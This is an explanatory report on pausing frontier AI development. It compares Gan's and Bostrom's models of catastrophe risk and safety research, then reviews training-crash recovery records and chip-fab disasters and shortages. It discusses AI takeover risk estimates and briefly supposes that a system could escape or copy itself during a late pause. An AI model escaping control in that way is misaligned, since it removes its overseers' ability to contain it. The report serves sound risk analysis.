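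But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument concerns a speed-up across all sectors, including those that produce protection. A pause that moves chips from capability research to safety research slows the first and speeds up the second, so their result is a better objection to a halt that stops both.

The benefit of catching up also depends on Gan's assumption that speed adds no danger of its own. Gan notes that catching up faster could add risk if the monthly step hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

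In a calculation with Gan's functions, a pause raises the risk of catastrophe if step hazard increases steeply enough with speed. After a year's pause at month 0, the lab passes each later stage faster than it would have without the pause. It passes a stage originally due at month 12 1.5 times as fast, and one due at month 18 about 1.35 times as fast. Suppose the monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed, scaled so that the no-pause risk stays the same at every stage. The faster catch-up then adds about 0.287 of step hazard, which exceeds the net saving of 0.173, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 78 percent instead of falling to 70. The pause would leave the probability unchanged if step hazard rose with roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

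Nobody knows the right power, but a lab that follows its original path after the pause avoids the problem, because it never goes faster than planned.

### What a year's delay buys

Gan also compares a pause with other ways to use the same amount of delay. The first three policies in the table delay at least one milestone by a full year, and the fourth causes no delay. The figures are the percentage points by which each policy reduces the 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

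| Policy | Safety research as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, research compute to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 4.9 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Slower development, with minimum shares for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 | −5.4 |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 0 |

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, how a lab uses the compute freed by a pause matters far more than the pause itself. Extra safety compute with no delay does better than a year's pause that gives all the freed compute to customers. Gan (2026) models reallocation without a delay further in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking compute from customers early in the takeoff, when serving them is worth least, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5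 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff.

Slower development is slightly better than a pause under the main assumptions, but it raises the risk if safety research is useless. Slowing down adds time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones, while an early pause adds time only while the AI is fairly safe. A government that doubts the value of safety research should therefore prefer the early pause, at least if the mathematical model describes catch-up correctly.

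A year could also be too short to meet a strict safety target. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's risk at about 1 percent a month. Gan uses a looser cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes about 4.05 units of knowledge, the natural log of that ratio.

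Even if a lab uses all its compute for safety research, it gains only about 0.236 units a month and needs at least 17.2 months to meet the cap. The takeoff lasts 18 months without a pause, so a year's delay allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the one-year limit on delay.

Gan finds a policy that meets both if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The lab uses all of its compute for safety for a year, then follows its original path a year late, with an eighth of its compute for capability and the rest for safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is still 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

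If the lab went back to using 5 percent of its compute for safety after the year-long pause, it would not meet the cap unless research were 1.08 times as productive as Gan assumes. So a pause can fail because of what the lab does afterward. At the productivity Gan assumes, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss to customers is a 7.5-month pause, after which the lab keeps 40 percent of its compute on safety. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the remaining risk is also about 8 percent.

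### Where the risk figures come from

Gan takes the 75 percent risk without a pause from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The other important input is the group's estimate that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause at month 0 with no growth in compute, then solves for the productivity of safety research that brings the risk down to 40 percent, which gives the 8.3 percent a month.

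It is therefore circular to cite the model as evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan acknowledges that the figures are implications of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. The 0.117 value of a month is also the same judgment in different units. Because the hazard falls during the wait, the year counts as 7.48 months at the initial rate, and 7.48 × 0.117 = 0.875. Subtracting that from the original 1.386 leaves 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

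If the group had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same fit would make safety research less than half as effective. A month of research would cut later hazard by 3.6 percent, and a month's pause at the start would be worth 0.048. Treating the assessors' regime as a pause is another weak point, because a cap on risk could stop a dangerous model at any time, while a pause at month 0 ends on schedule whatever researchers have found.

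Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 25 percent forecast of AI takeover by 2100 from the group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. At 25 percent, all the hazards shrink in proportion, and a month's pause at the start cuts the risk by about 1.8 percentage points instead of 3.0. Because *A* and *w* shrink by the same factor, the value of a month's pause still turns negative at month 15.9, so people who disagree about the overall danger could agree about when to pause.

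Other assumptions do affect the timing. Gan splits the danger evenly between state and step hazard. If it were all step hazard, a pause with no learning would not change the risk, whenever it began. If the takeoff took 36 months instead of 18, a year's pause with no learning could start as late as month 30 without raising the risk. The same pause at the start would lower the risk by 2.3 points instead of 4.7.

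The assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does seems more important. Under it, a late pause prolongs exposure to a very dangerous AI when another month or two of development would end the danger. Gan justifies the assumption by arguing that a highly capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continued after the takeoff, knowledge gained during a late pause would reduce the risk in that later period too. Anyone who doubts the assumption therefore has reason to view a late pause more favorably than the 15.9-month cutoff suggests.

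The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules, and it represents the lab's rival only as a limit on delay. Gan analyzes a pause by two competing countries in another paper.

### The case for pausing at the end

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks a similar question from the point of view of people alive today. They may die in an AI catastrophe, but they may also die of disease or old age before a successful AI can cure them. In the basic model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. All the AI danger comes at one moment, the launch, and safety research steadily reduces it:

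*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*).

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and *r* is the rate of safety progress. The best launch date is when

*r* × *p* = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁,

where *m*₀ = 1/40 is the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 is the chance afterwards. The left side is how much another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk. The right side is what that year costs, mostly the 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The small last term gives credit for living through the wait.

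Bostrom's model, like Gan's *mA* − *w*, compares the danger that safety work removes with the danger of waiting. In Gan's model, the danger of waiting comes from living alongside a dangerous AI, while in Bostrom's it comes from ordinary human mortality.

In the model, if the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months, which lowers the risk only to 18.6 percent. At the same rate of decline, it is best to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5 percent and to wait more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If a 20 percent risk instead falls by half each year, the best wait is 2.6 years.

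Many people will find launching at 18.6 percent reckless. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring haste, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The high tolerance for risk follows from what Bostrom counts, which excludes future generations. He says that other factors would matter in deciding what is best overall.

The best length of wait depends heavily on what one counts as the harm of waiting. Suppose one cares only about humanity's survival, and other catastrophes have a hypothetical 0.5 percent chance per year of ending it. With the same 10 percent yearly safety progress, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 18.6 to about 4.5 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to 14 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that risks of a few percent could easily be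 rational for humanity to accept, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger ones. Bostrom's short waits are therefore not a good argument against a long pause for a reader who gives future generations much weight.

Bostrom's more detailed model addresses temporary interruptions more directly, because it separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers make faster safety progress once they have the system, because they can test it, adjust it and use it in their work. In the main scenarios, safety work removes risk at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and at 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent a year, and later to 2 percent.

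At those rates, the first 3.6 months cut a 20 percent launch risk to about 14 percent. The same time spent years earlier, when safety improves by 5 percent a year, would cut it only to 19.7 percent. The recommended pauses are therefore short and late. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, the recommended pause for a starting risk of 20 percent is about nine months, taken once AGI exists. If AGI is already available, the recommended pause for the same risk is 1.3 years.

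If tests can show how dangerous a system is, the best length for a pause depends on their results. Bostrom adds a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. The developer does not know the initial risk and updates its estimate after every result. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because good results make an earlier launch worthwhile. By Bostrom's measure, both outcomes are better overall than a pause of fixed length.

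Bostrom and Gan reach nearly opposite conclusions about timing because their models differ in two assumptions. In Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up at least tenfold when AGI arrives, while Gan considers at most a threefold improvement. Bostrom also assumes that nothing dangerous happens before the launch, so learning about safety earlier prevents no harm in that period. In Gan's model, the nearly finished system is already very dangerous, so safety knowledge gained late comes after most of the period when it could have helped.

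A pause at the end also leaves little room for catch-up, since the system already exists and only its deployment has to wait. But the developer has to keep the system under control during the wait. If it can, the state hazard is much lower than Gan assumes and Bostrom's late pause looks better. If the system could escape or copy itself while researchers test it, the late pause would come after the danger had begun. Bostrom also warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Neither set of equations includes this political risk.

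## Engineering records of crashes and restarts during training

The calculations with Gan's equations assume that a halted lab returns to full speed as soon as the halt ends. A single large training run can crash hundreds of times, and each restart is a chance to check that assumption. Several companies have published how often their runs crashed and how much time they lost.

### What a checkpoint holds

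In each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples and adjust the weights slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer keeps running averages of the recent adjustments to each weight and uses them to choose the next adjustment.

A checkpoint therefore needs the weights, the optimizer's averages and the run's position in the training data. Without the position, the restarted run could skip some examples or repeat others. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta saves the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. It saves the data position at every step, because the position takes up very little space.

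Each checkpoint took up about 1.3 terabytes in the training of a model with 102 billion weights, described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup. For RL training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two items to what a checkpoint saves, the state of the random-number generators and a pointer into the replay buffer, which stores the model's earlier attempts at its tasks.

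### What happens when a chip fails

In most large runs, all the chips must finish a step and exchange results before any of them can start the next one, so a single failed chip can stop thousands of others.

The first task after a failure is to detect it. A broken chip may produce no error message, so the other chips wait for its results. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the training software's default time limit for this wait was about ten minutes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that checks the machines every few seconds and detects a lost graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of training chip, within about ten seconds.

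Engineers or their software must then find the faulty machine. This usually takes 2 to 15 minutes if there is a clear error message, but one silent stall took ByteDance's engineers more than 90 minutes to diagnose by hand. ByteRobust saves time by removing a whole group of suspect machines, typically eight, even though only one or two are usually faulty.

ByteDance keeps a few tested machines on standby to replace failed ones, which made recovery up to 11 times faster in its tests. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a way to swap in a spare machine without restarting the whole job.

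The chips then reconnect and load the checkpoint. At Meta, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. On Lablup's cluster of 504 GPUs, loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. Finally, the run repeats every step it had completed since the last save.

### How often to save

If training stalls during each save, frequent saves waste time. If saves are rare, each failure destroys more work. Let *C* be the stall per save, *T* the time between saves and *M* the mean time between failures. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work on average. The fraction of time lost is

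*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

Longer intervals shrink the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when

*T* = √(2*CM*).

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule, after Young, who published it in 1974, and Daly, who refined it to include recovery time. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. At the best interval, the fraction of time lost is √(2*C*/*M*).

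Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model from 2024, is a useful historical example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.78 hours, which is about 10,000 seconds. If each save stalled training for 10 seconds, which is an assumption, the best interval would be

*T* = √(2 × 10 × 10,000) ≈ 447 seconds,

or about 7.5 minutes. The lost time would be √(20/10,000), or about 4.5 percent, before counting the time needed to restart.

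Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned, and engineers can save just before a planned stop. If we count only the 419 unexpected ones, the interval between saves is 7.9 minutes and the loss is 4.2 percent. Meta reported that the run spent over 90 percent of its time on useful training, so the average interruption wasted less than 17 minutes in total. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

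Newer systems have nearly eliminated the stall. In ByteDance's tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, ByteRobust stalled training for at most 0.04 seconds per save, because it copies the data to the memory of other machines while training continues. With that stall, the Llama 3 example works out to a save every 28 seconds and a loss of 0.3 percent. Nearly all the remaining lost time is then spent finding the fault and restarting.

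Missing the rule's best interval also adds little lost time. In the main phase of the run that Lablup studied, failures came every 56 hours on average and a save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes instead, which by the same formula raised the lost time only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent.

### Newer records

The table compares the Llama 3 run with records published in 2025 and 2026. Google's figures come from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on models it trained on its own chips, called TPUs. ByteDance's second model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.

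| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 GPUs | 466 in 54 days | over 90% |
| ByteDance, standard model | 9,600 GPUs | 175 in three months | up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 GPUs | 125 in one month | somewhat lower |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 TPUs | several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
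| Lablup's cluster | 480 GPUs in use | 23 in 1,294 hours | not reported |

The companies define productive time differently. Google's 93.4 percent is the share of time that the chips spent computing, but about 4.5 percent of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. Excluding those steps lowers the share to about 89 percent. The records also come from successful runs. Companies have little reason to publish the logs of runs they abandoned, so the typical run may go worse than these.

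Larger clusters fail more often, so engineers have had to shorten recovery. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google raised the productive share of its largest job from 85 to 97 percent by keeping spare copies of the training state in memory. For Gemini 2.5, the software dropped the failed group of chips and continued with the rest at about 97 percent of normal speed, so each failure delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. With three failures an hour, ten-minute recoveries would have taken up half the run.

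At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover, which could leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the affected group has to restart. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes, and they calculate that it raises productive time to 80 percent. Keeping losses to a few percent therefore takes engineering work, and a lab that doubles its cluster without improving its recovery software could lose far more.

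ByteDance's engineers also hold back non-urgent code changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and install them during the restart. Over the two runs, such changes made the chips 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as they were at the start. Most of these improvements would have come without the crashes, which only made them less disruptive to install, so little of the gain counts as catch-up.

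A run cannot make up time lost to a crash by going faster afterwards, because its chips were already working as fast as they could. A run that loses an hour finishes an hour late, unless the developer skips some training or hurries the later stages. However, developers expect crashes and can allow for them in their schedules, so a normal number of crashes need not delay a release.

### Unstable training

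Sometimes the model's error on its training data, which should decline slowly, rises sharply even though the machines are working properly. Restarting from the latest checkpoint may not help, because the saved weights and the upcoming data may already contain the conditions that caused the spike.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually detailed record for a model with 375 billion parameters. Training returned 40 times to a checkpoint older than the latest one, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 2 percent of that phase of training.

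In one case, the error jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The software resumed from step 199,500, and the spike returned at almost the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 solved the problem, but another soon appeared near step 200,520. The software resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed training to continue past that point.

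The engineers deliberately did not limit how many times the run could fail at the same step, because repeated failures there are a sign that a person needs to decide how far back to go. Going back requires old checkpoints, so the team kept one from about every 5,000 steps.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek also had notable trouble with instability, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). When a spike occurs, its software rolls the run back a short way and then trains for a while in a more stable mode that takes about 20 percent longer. The Llama 3 run needed no such interventions. Instability depends on the design of the model and its training, so a lab that tries something new can't predict it well from earlier runs.

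### Silent data corruption

A damaged chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the chips share their results at every step, one chip's error can spread to the entire model, and the next checkpoint saves the corrupted model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which studied the problem by inserting faults, warns that even an isolated error can disrupt training or make the model worse.

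In the later Meta run, corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

Such faults are rare per chip but common in a large cluster. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Google expected a similar rate for its first Gemini models, one every week or two.

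Detection of corrupted computations has improved. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the two versions. It repeated 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. Google could then identify a faulty chip within minutes instead of the many hours it had taken in earlier runs. The detection system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* slows training by only 0.86 percent. However, these methods catch only the corruption they check for, and nobody knows how much goes unnoticed. Wan and colleagues found that a standard diagnostic tool from Nvidia caught only 70 percent of cases.

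### Losing the site, the cluster or the staff

A checkpoint is useless if it is destroyed along with the computers. ByteRobust keeps its fast copies on other machines in the same cluster, which protects against the failure of a few machines but not against a fire or a long power cut. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small, frequent copies in nearby memory and moving full ones to remote storage. The K2-Horizon team similarly copied its checkpoints to Amazon's cloud.

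A lab with a safe copy still needs somewhere to run it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, so it would still have had chips if it had lost one of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that divides training among separate groups of chips, so most of the run continues if one group fails. In simulations of frequent failures with a 5-billion-parameter model, the method matched the results of ordinary training with only about a hundredth of the communication capacity between groups. If a lab spread a run evenly over four sites and lost one, a month of remaining work would take about 40 days. A lab with a single site would have to rent or rebuild, and a chip shortage would make either much slower.

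A lab can also lose its place on a shared cluster. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training open models on a new cluster where, once it opened to other users, every restart had to wait in a queue until enough machines were free. Lablup's operators needed 60 of their 63 machines at once. After one hardware replacement, restarts failed for hours because nobody had renewed the software licenses for the new chips, even though nothing was wrong with the checkpoint.

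Downtime also depends on staff. When people had to restart the Lablup run, the median downtime was 3.3 hours. The longest was 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or on weekends. Automatic restarts had a median of 1.9 hours, but only four succeeded, too few to show how much automation helps. These delays all happened while the lab still employed people who knew the run. If the main engineers left during a long halt, their replacements would have the checkpoint but would need time to learn how to keep the run stable.

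### From crashes to chosen halts

These records support the assumption that a lab can return to full speed quickly after a short technical stop. Most faults delayed training by minutes or hours, and none of the outages lasted weeks. Together, the faults usually took up a few percent of a run, or around a tenth in the worse cases.

A longer halt would probably not make restarting much harder, because the saved files do not deteriorate. The K2-Horizon team started the second phase of its largest run from the weights alone. It discarded the optimizer's averages, changed the mix of training data and spent the first 1,000 of 240,000 steps gradually returning its weight updates to full size. A lab could do the same after several months, using any better data it had collected in the meantime. It would lose little of its earlier computation, provided it still had the chips and the people.

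The Llama 3 run lost less than five and a half days in total to 466 interruptions, but a single pause of that length would have very different effects on risk. Nobody can start a safety project in a 17-minute gap that ends without warning, and the engineers on duty spend it fixing the fault. During a deliberate halt, such as the one OpenAI decided on in 2026, managers can give staff and chips other work for as long as it lasts.

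Crashes also have little effect on competition. Every large developer has them, so they rarely change anyone's lead by much, and rivals usually do not hear about them until a technical report appears months later. A public pause, however, could lead rivals to speed up or pause too. Even a complete record of crashes therefore could not show whether a deliberate pause lowers or raises the risk of a catastrophe.

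## Fab disasters and chip shortages

A crashed training run can resume within hours because its chips, files and engineers are still there. A disaster at a chip factory doesn't stop training at first, because labs keep using the chips they have, but months later a delivery falls short. Some of these factories have stopped production for weeks or months, so their records are a closer comparison to proposed training pauses than crash logs are.

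### Why a fab restarts slowly

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers, with many chips on each wafer. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months. The fab runs day and night, so whenever something goes wrong, it has half-finished wafers at every stage.

A power cut or a strong jolt ruins some of the wafers being processed in a fab, and the fab has to start replacements from the beginning. If a wafer takes 90 days to process and a tenth of them are ruined, the fab loses about nine days of output even if it restarts at once.

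Chipmaking machines print patterns only nanometers wide, so a small shift can spoil them. After an earthquake in Taiwan in January 2025, the trade site SemiMedia reported that precision equipment might need recalibration, which could delay the return to full production.

A fully repaired fab can't ship chips from new wafers until those wafers have gone through every production step. Customers first receive chips from stock and from wafers that survived, so their shortage may be worst after the fab has restarted.

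### The Naka factory in 2011 and 2021

The Japanese company Renesas makes microcontrollers, the small chips that control things like car engines. Its fab at Naka, northeast of Tokyo, has had two long shutdowns.

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 severely damaged an electrical substation near the Renesas plant and left the plant with very little power. After an inspection found that the clean room and production facilities were usable, Renesas initially planned to restart in July. Repairs went faster than planned, and according to Power Systems Design, the two production lines restarted on June 1 and June 6, 82 and 87 days after the earthquake.

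Evertiq (2011) reported that chips from the restarted lines would reach customers only from the end of August, a further wait of almost three months. According to an earlier Evertiq report, Renesas expected stock and chips already in assembly to cover about 70 percent of orders due by the end of May. Renesas also moved some products to its Saijo factory and planned to use outside manufacturers. With their help, Renesas (2011) expected supply to return to its old level by the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake.

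Toyota, which bought these chips through suppliers such as Denso, returned to its earlier production level in three months. Matsuo, a management researcher at Kobe University, wrote a case study asking why it took even that long, though Renesas needed about twice as much time. Stocks and substitute factories presumably kept some of the delay from reaching car production.

The second stop began on March 19, 2021, when a fire damaged part of the same fab. Renesas restarted production on April 17 at just under 10 percent of capacity and aimed for 100 percent by the end of May (Renesas, 2021). It missed that target, partly because it had to replace burned machines. The last replacement, a wafer polisher, arrived 69 days after the fire, and output at the end of May was 88 percent of normal, according to a Renesas update. Output reached 100 percent on June 24, and Renesas expected shipments to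 follow around the third week of July.

The fab was completely idle for 29 days but lost about 53 days' worth of output, assuming production rose in a straight line between the reported figures. Customers waited about four months for normal shipments, except where other factories could fill the gap.

### Earthquakes at TSMC

Naka's microcontrollers have little to do with AI training. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) matters far more, because it manufactures the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design.

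On September 21, 1999, an earthquake struck an industrial park where TSMC had six fabs. The fabs lost power, but their building systems survived. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on day three and all of it on day five. Production was at 20 percent on day five and 90 percent on day eight, which suggests a loss of about six days' output. UMC (1999), a rival chipmaker, reported that 90 percent of its machines were running again by September 27 and that it expected to scrap less than a tenth of its wafers in production.

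TSMC has since anchored its equipment and fitted dampers that reduce the shaking in its buildings by 15 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2024). It added an early warning system in 2015. After the April 3, 2024 earthquake, all its fabs were back to normal within three days, as TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports, and the company promised to make up the lost output within the quarter. The power stayed on this time, and the most advanced printing machines were not damaged, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*.

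The January 2025 earthquakes cost more, about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. SemiMedia reported that they affected 20,000 wafers, roughly half a day's output for TSMC, which was processing about 37,000 a day. TSMC (2025) warned that its first-quarter revenue would be near the bottom of its forecast of $25 billion to $25.8 billion, but left its full-year forecast unchanged. First-quarter revenue was $25.53 billion, according to the TSMC results, slightly above the middle of the range. Either the company recovered most of the lost production within weeks or sales were better than expected for other reasons.

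| Event | Stopped for | Full output after | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 earthquake, TSMC | about 4 days | 90% by day 8 | about 6 days' worth |
| 2011 earthquake, Naka | 82 and 87 days | over 6 months expected for supply | other factories replaced part |
| 2021 fire, Naka | 29 days | 97 days, shipments about 4 months | about 53 days' worth, part replaced elsewhere |
| April 2024 earthquake, TSMC | up to 3 days | 3 days | TSMC planned to make it up that quarter |
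| January 2025 earthquakes, TSMC | no figure | no figure | about half a day's worth |

The Naka fab also stopped for a weaker earthquake on February 13, 2021, and was back at full capacity on February 21, according to Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*. The same fab has therefore taken between eight days and half a year to recover. The length of a stop depended more on whether the fab had power and whether it had to replace machines than on what caused the stop.

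The effect on prices depended on how much stock there was. After the earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, the memory maker Micron stopped quoting prices, and Samsung and SK Hynix did the same although neither had memory fabs there, according to I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines* (2024). Prices hardly moved, because supply was ample. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* also cites full inventories and weak demand. By contrast, the floods in Thailand in late 2011 swamped factories that made a large share of the world's hard disk drives, and drive prices jumped and stayed high for more than a year. The freeze that cut off power in Texas in February 2021 kept Samsung's fab in Austin below normal output for over a month, when chips were already scarce.

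Spare capacity also determines whether a fab can catch up. A fab that can run 5 percent above its normal rate can make up half a day's lost output in ten days, but needs 20 months to make up a lost month. After an earthquake in December 2025, TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* still attributed the negligible impact to spare capacity and inventory. A fab already running at its limit can't make up anything, and by late 2026 TSMC had more orders than it could fill. The same earthquake would now probably leave some customer short of chips, though that customer might be a phone maker rather than an AI lab.

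### One missing delivery

A lab that misses one month's chips falls short by a shrinking percentage if later ones arrive on time. To turn that shortfall into a remaining delay, suppose the lab's installed compute is 1 at the start and doubles every six months. After *t* months it should be

*K*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/6).

The first month's delivery is 2^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.122. If a disaster wipes out that delivery and every later one arrives on its original date, the lab is always short by the same 0.122. By month 12 the lab should have 4 and has about 3.88. It reaches 4 when

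2^(*t*/6) = 4 + 0.122

*t* = 6 × log₂ 4.122 ≈ 12.26,

which is about eight days late.

| Original date | Shortfall in compute | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10.9% | 27 days |
| Month 6 | 6.1% | 16 days |
| Month 12 | 3.1% | 8 days |
| Month 24 | 0.8% | 2 days |

Nobody has to work faster for this catch-up to happen, since the later deliveries are so much bigger.

Suppose instead that the size of each delivery depends on the compute the lab already has, for instance because it buys new chips with revenue from its existing ones. Then the lost month makes every later delivery 10.9 percent smaller too, and the lab stays a full month behind for as long as the growth continues.

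A fire at a working fab is closer to the first case. The fab's later output doesn't depend on how many chips a lab owns, and large labs pay for much of their compute with investors' money. A fire at a fab under construction is closer to the second case, since all of the fab's planned output comes late.

In Gan's model, where research speed grows with the square root of compute, losing a month of chips can delay a capability by less or more than losing a month of research. A capability due in month 18 arrives about 7 days late if the lab loses the first month's delivery and the rest keep to plan, and about 20 days late if later deliveries shrink as well. Stopping capability research for that first month while chips kept arriving would delay it by 11 days.

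By this arithmetic, the real shocks would cause very small delays. If a lab had lost half a day of deliveries to the January 2025 earthquakes, its compute a year later would have been about three and a half hours behind schedule. If a lab's only chip supplier had a fire as bad as Naka's, the lab's compute would be about two weeks behind schedule after a year.

In Gan's equations, such a delay would reduce the risk slightly. Safety research there depends on its share of compute and not on the amount, so a missing delivery slows capability research but leaves safety research at its usual pace. An extra week of safety research would cut the hazard at month 18 by about 2 percent of its value. The real gain would be smaller, because safety researchers also need chips and would lose some of their experiments. They also would not get the idle chips that a deliberate pause might give them.

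### Shortages

A shortage can reduce every delivery for years, so its effect on compute can grow over time. Suppose memory accounts for a tenth of the price of an AI server, and memory becomes 4.5 times as expensive. The server then costs 35 percent more, and a fixed budget buys 26 percent fewer servers. If the higher price persists, a lab whose compute would otherwise double every six months ends up about 2.6 months behind. It catches up only once prices fall or it finds more money.

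Three recent shortages affected different kinds of chips. In one, carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic and could not get their places in the queue back when car sales recovered. By 2021 the shortage was forcing them to stop or cut production, according to the chipmaker Toshiba. It was worst for the older, cheaper chips used in cars and appliances. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the shortage continued. GPT-4 might have come sooner in a normal market, but the shortage did not stop frontier training.

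In 2023, AI processors themselves ran short. Companies that wanted to copy ChatGPT's success ordered more of Nvidia's H100 chips than it could deliver, and many waited for months. An important bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Fabs could not remove this bottleneck just by making more wafers.

The memory shortage that began in 2025 is larger. It affects DRAM, the working memory of computers, and especially high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM placed next to an AI processor. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. Almost all of the increase in revenue therefore came from higher prices, which were on average about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 divided by 1.04).

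*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that by late October price rises were slowing but the shortage was getting worse. Industry sources cited in the article expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with shipments that were still growing in the summer, so the forecast may describe the supply left for ordinary buyers. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028.

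AI companies are a main cause of this shortage, but other buyers seem to suffer more from it. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across industries to AI demand for high-bandwidth memory. At TSMC, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68 percent in the third, while smartphones fell from 26 to 21 percent. When chips are scarce, they go to the buyers willing to pay the most, which are often AI companies.

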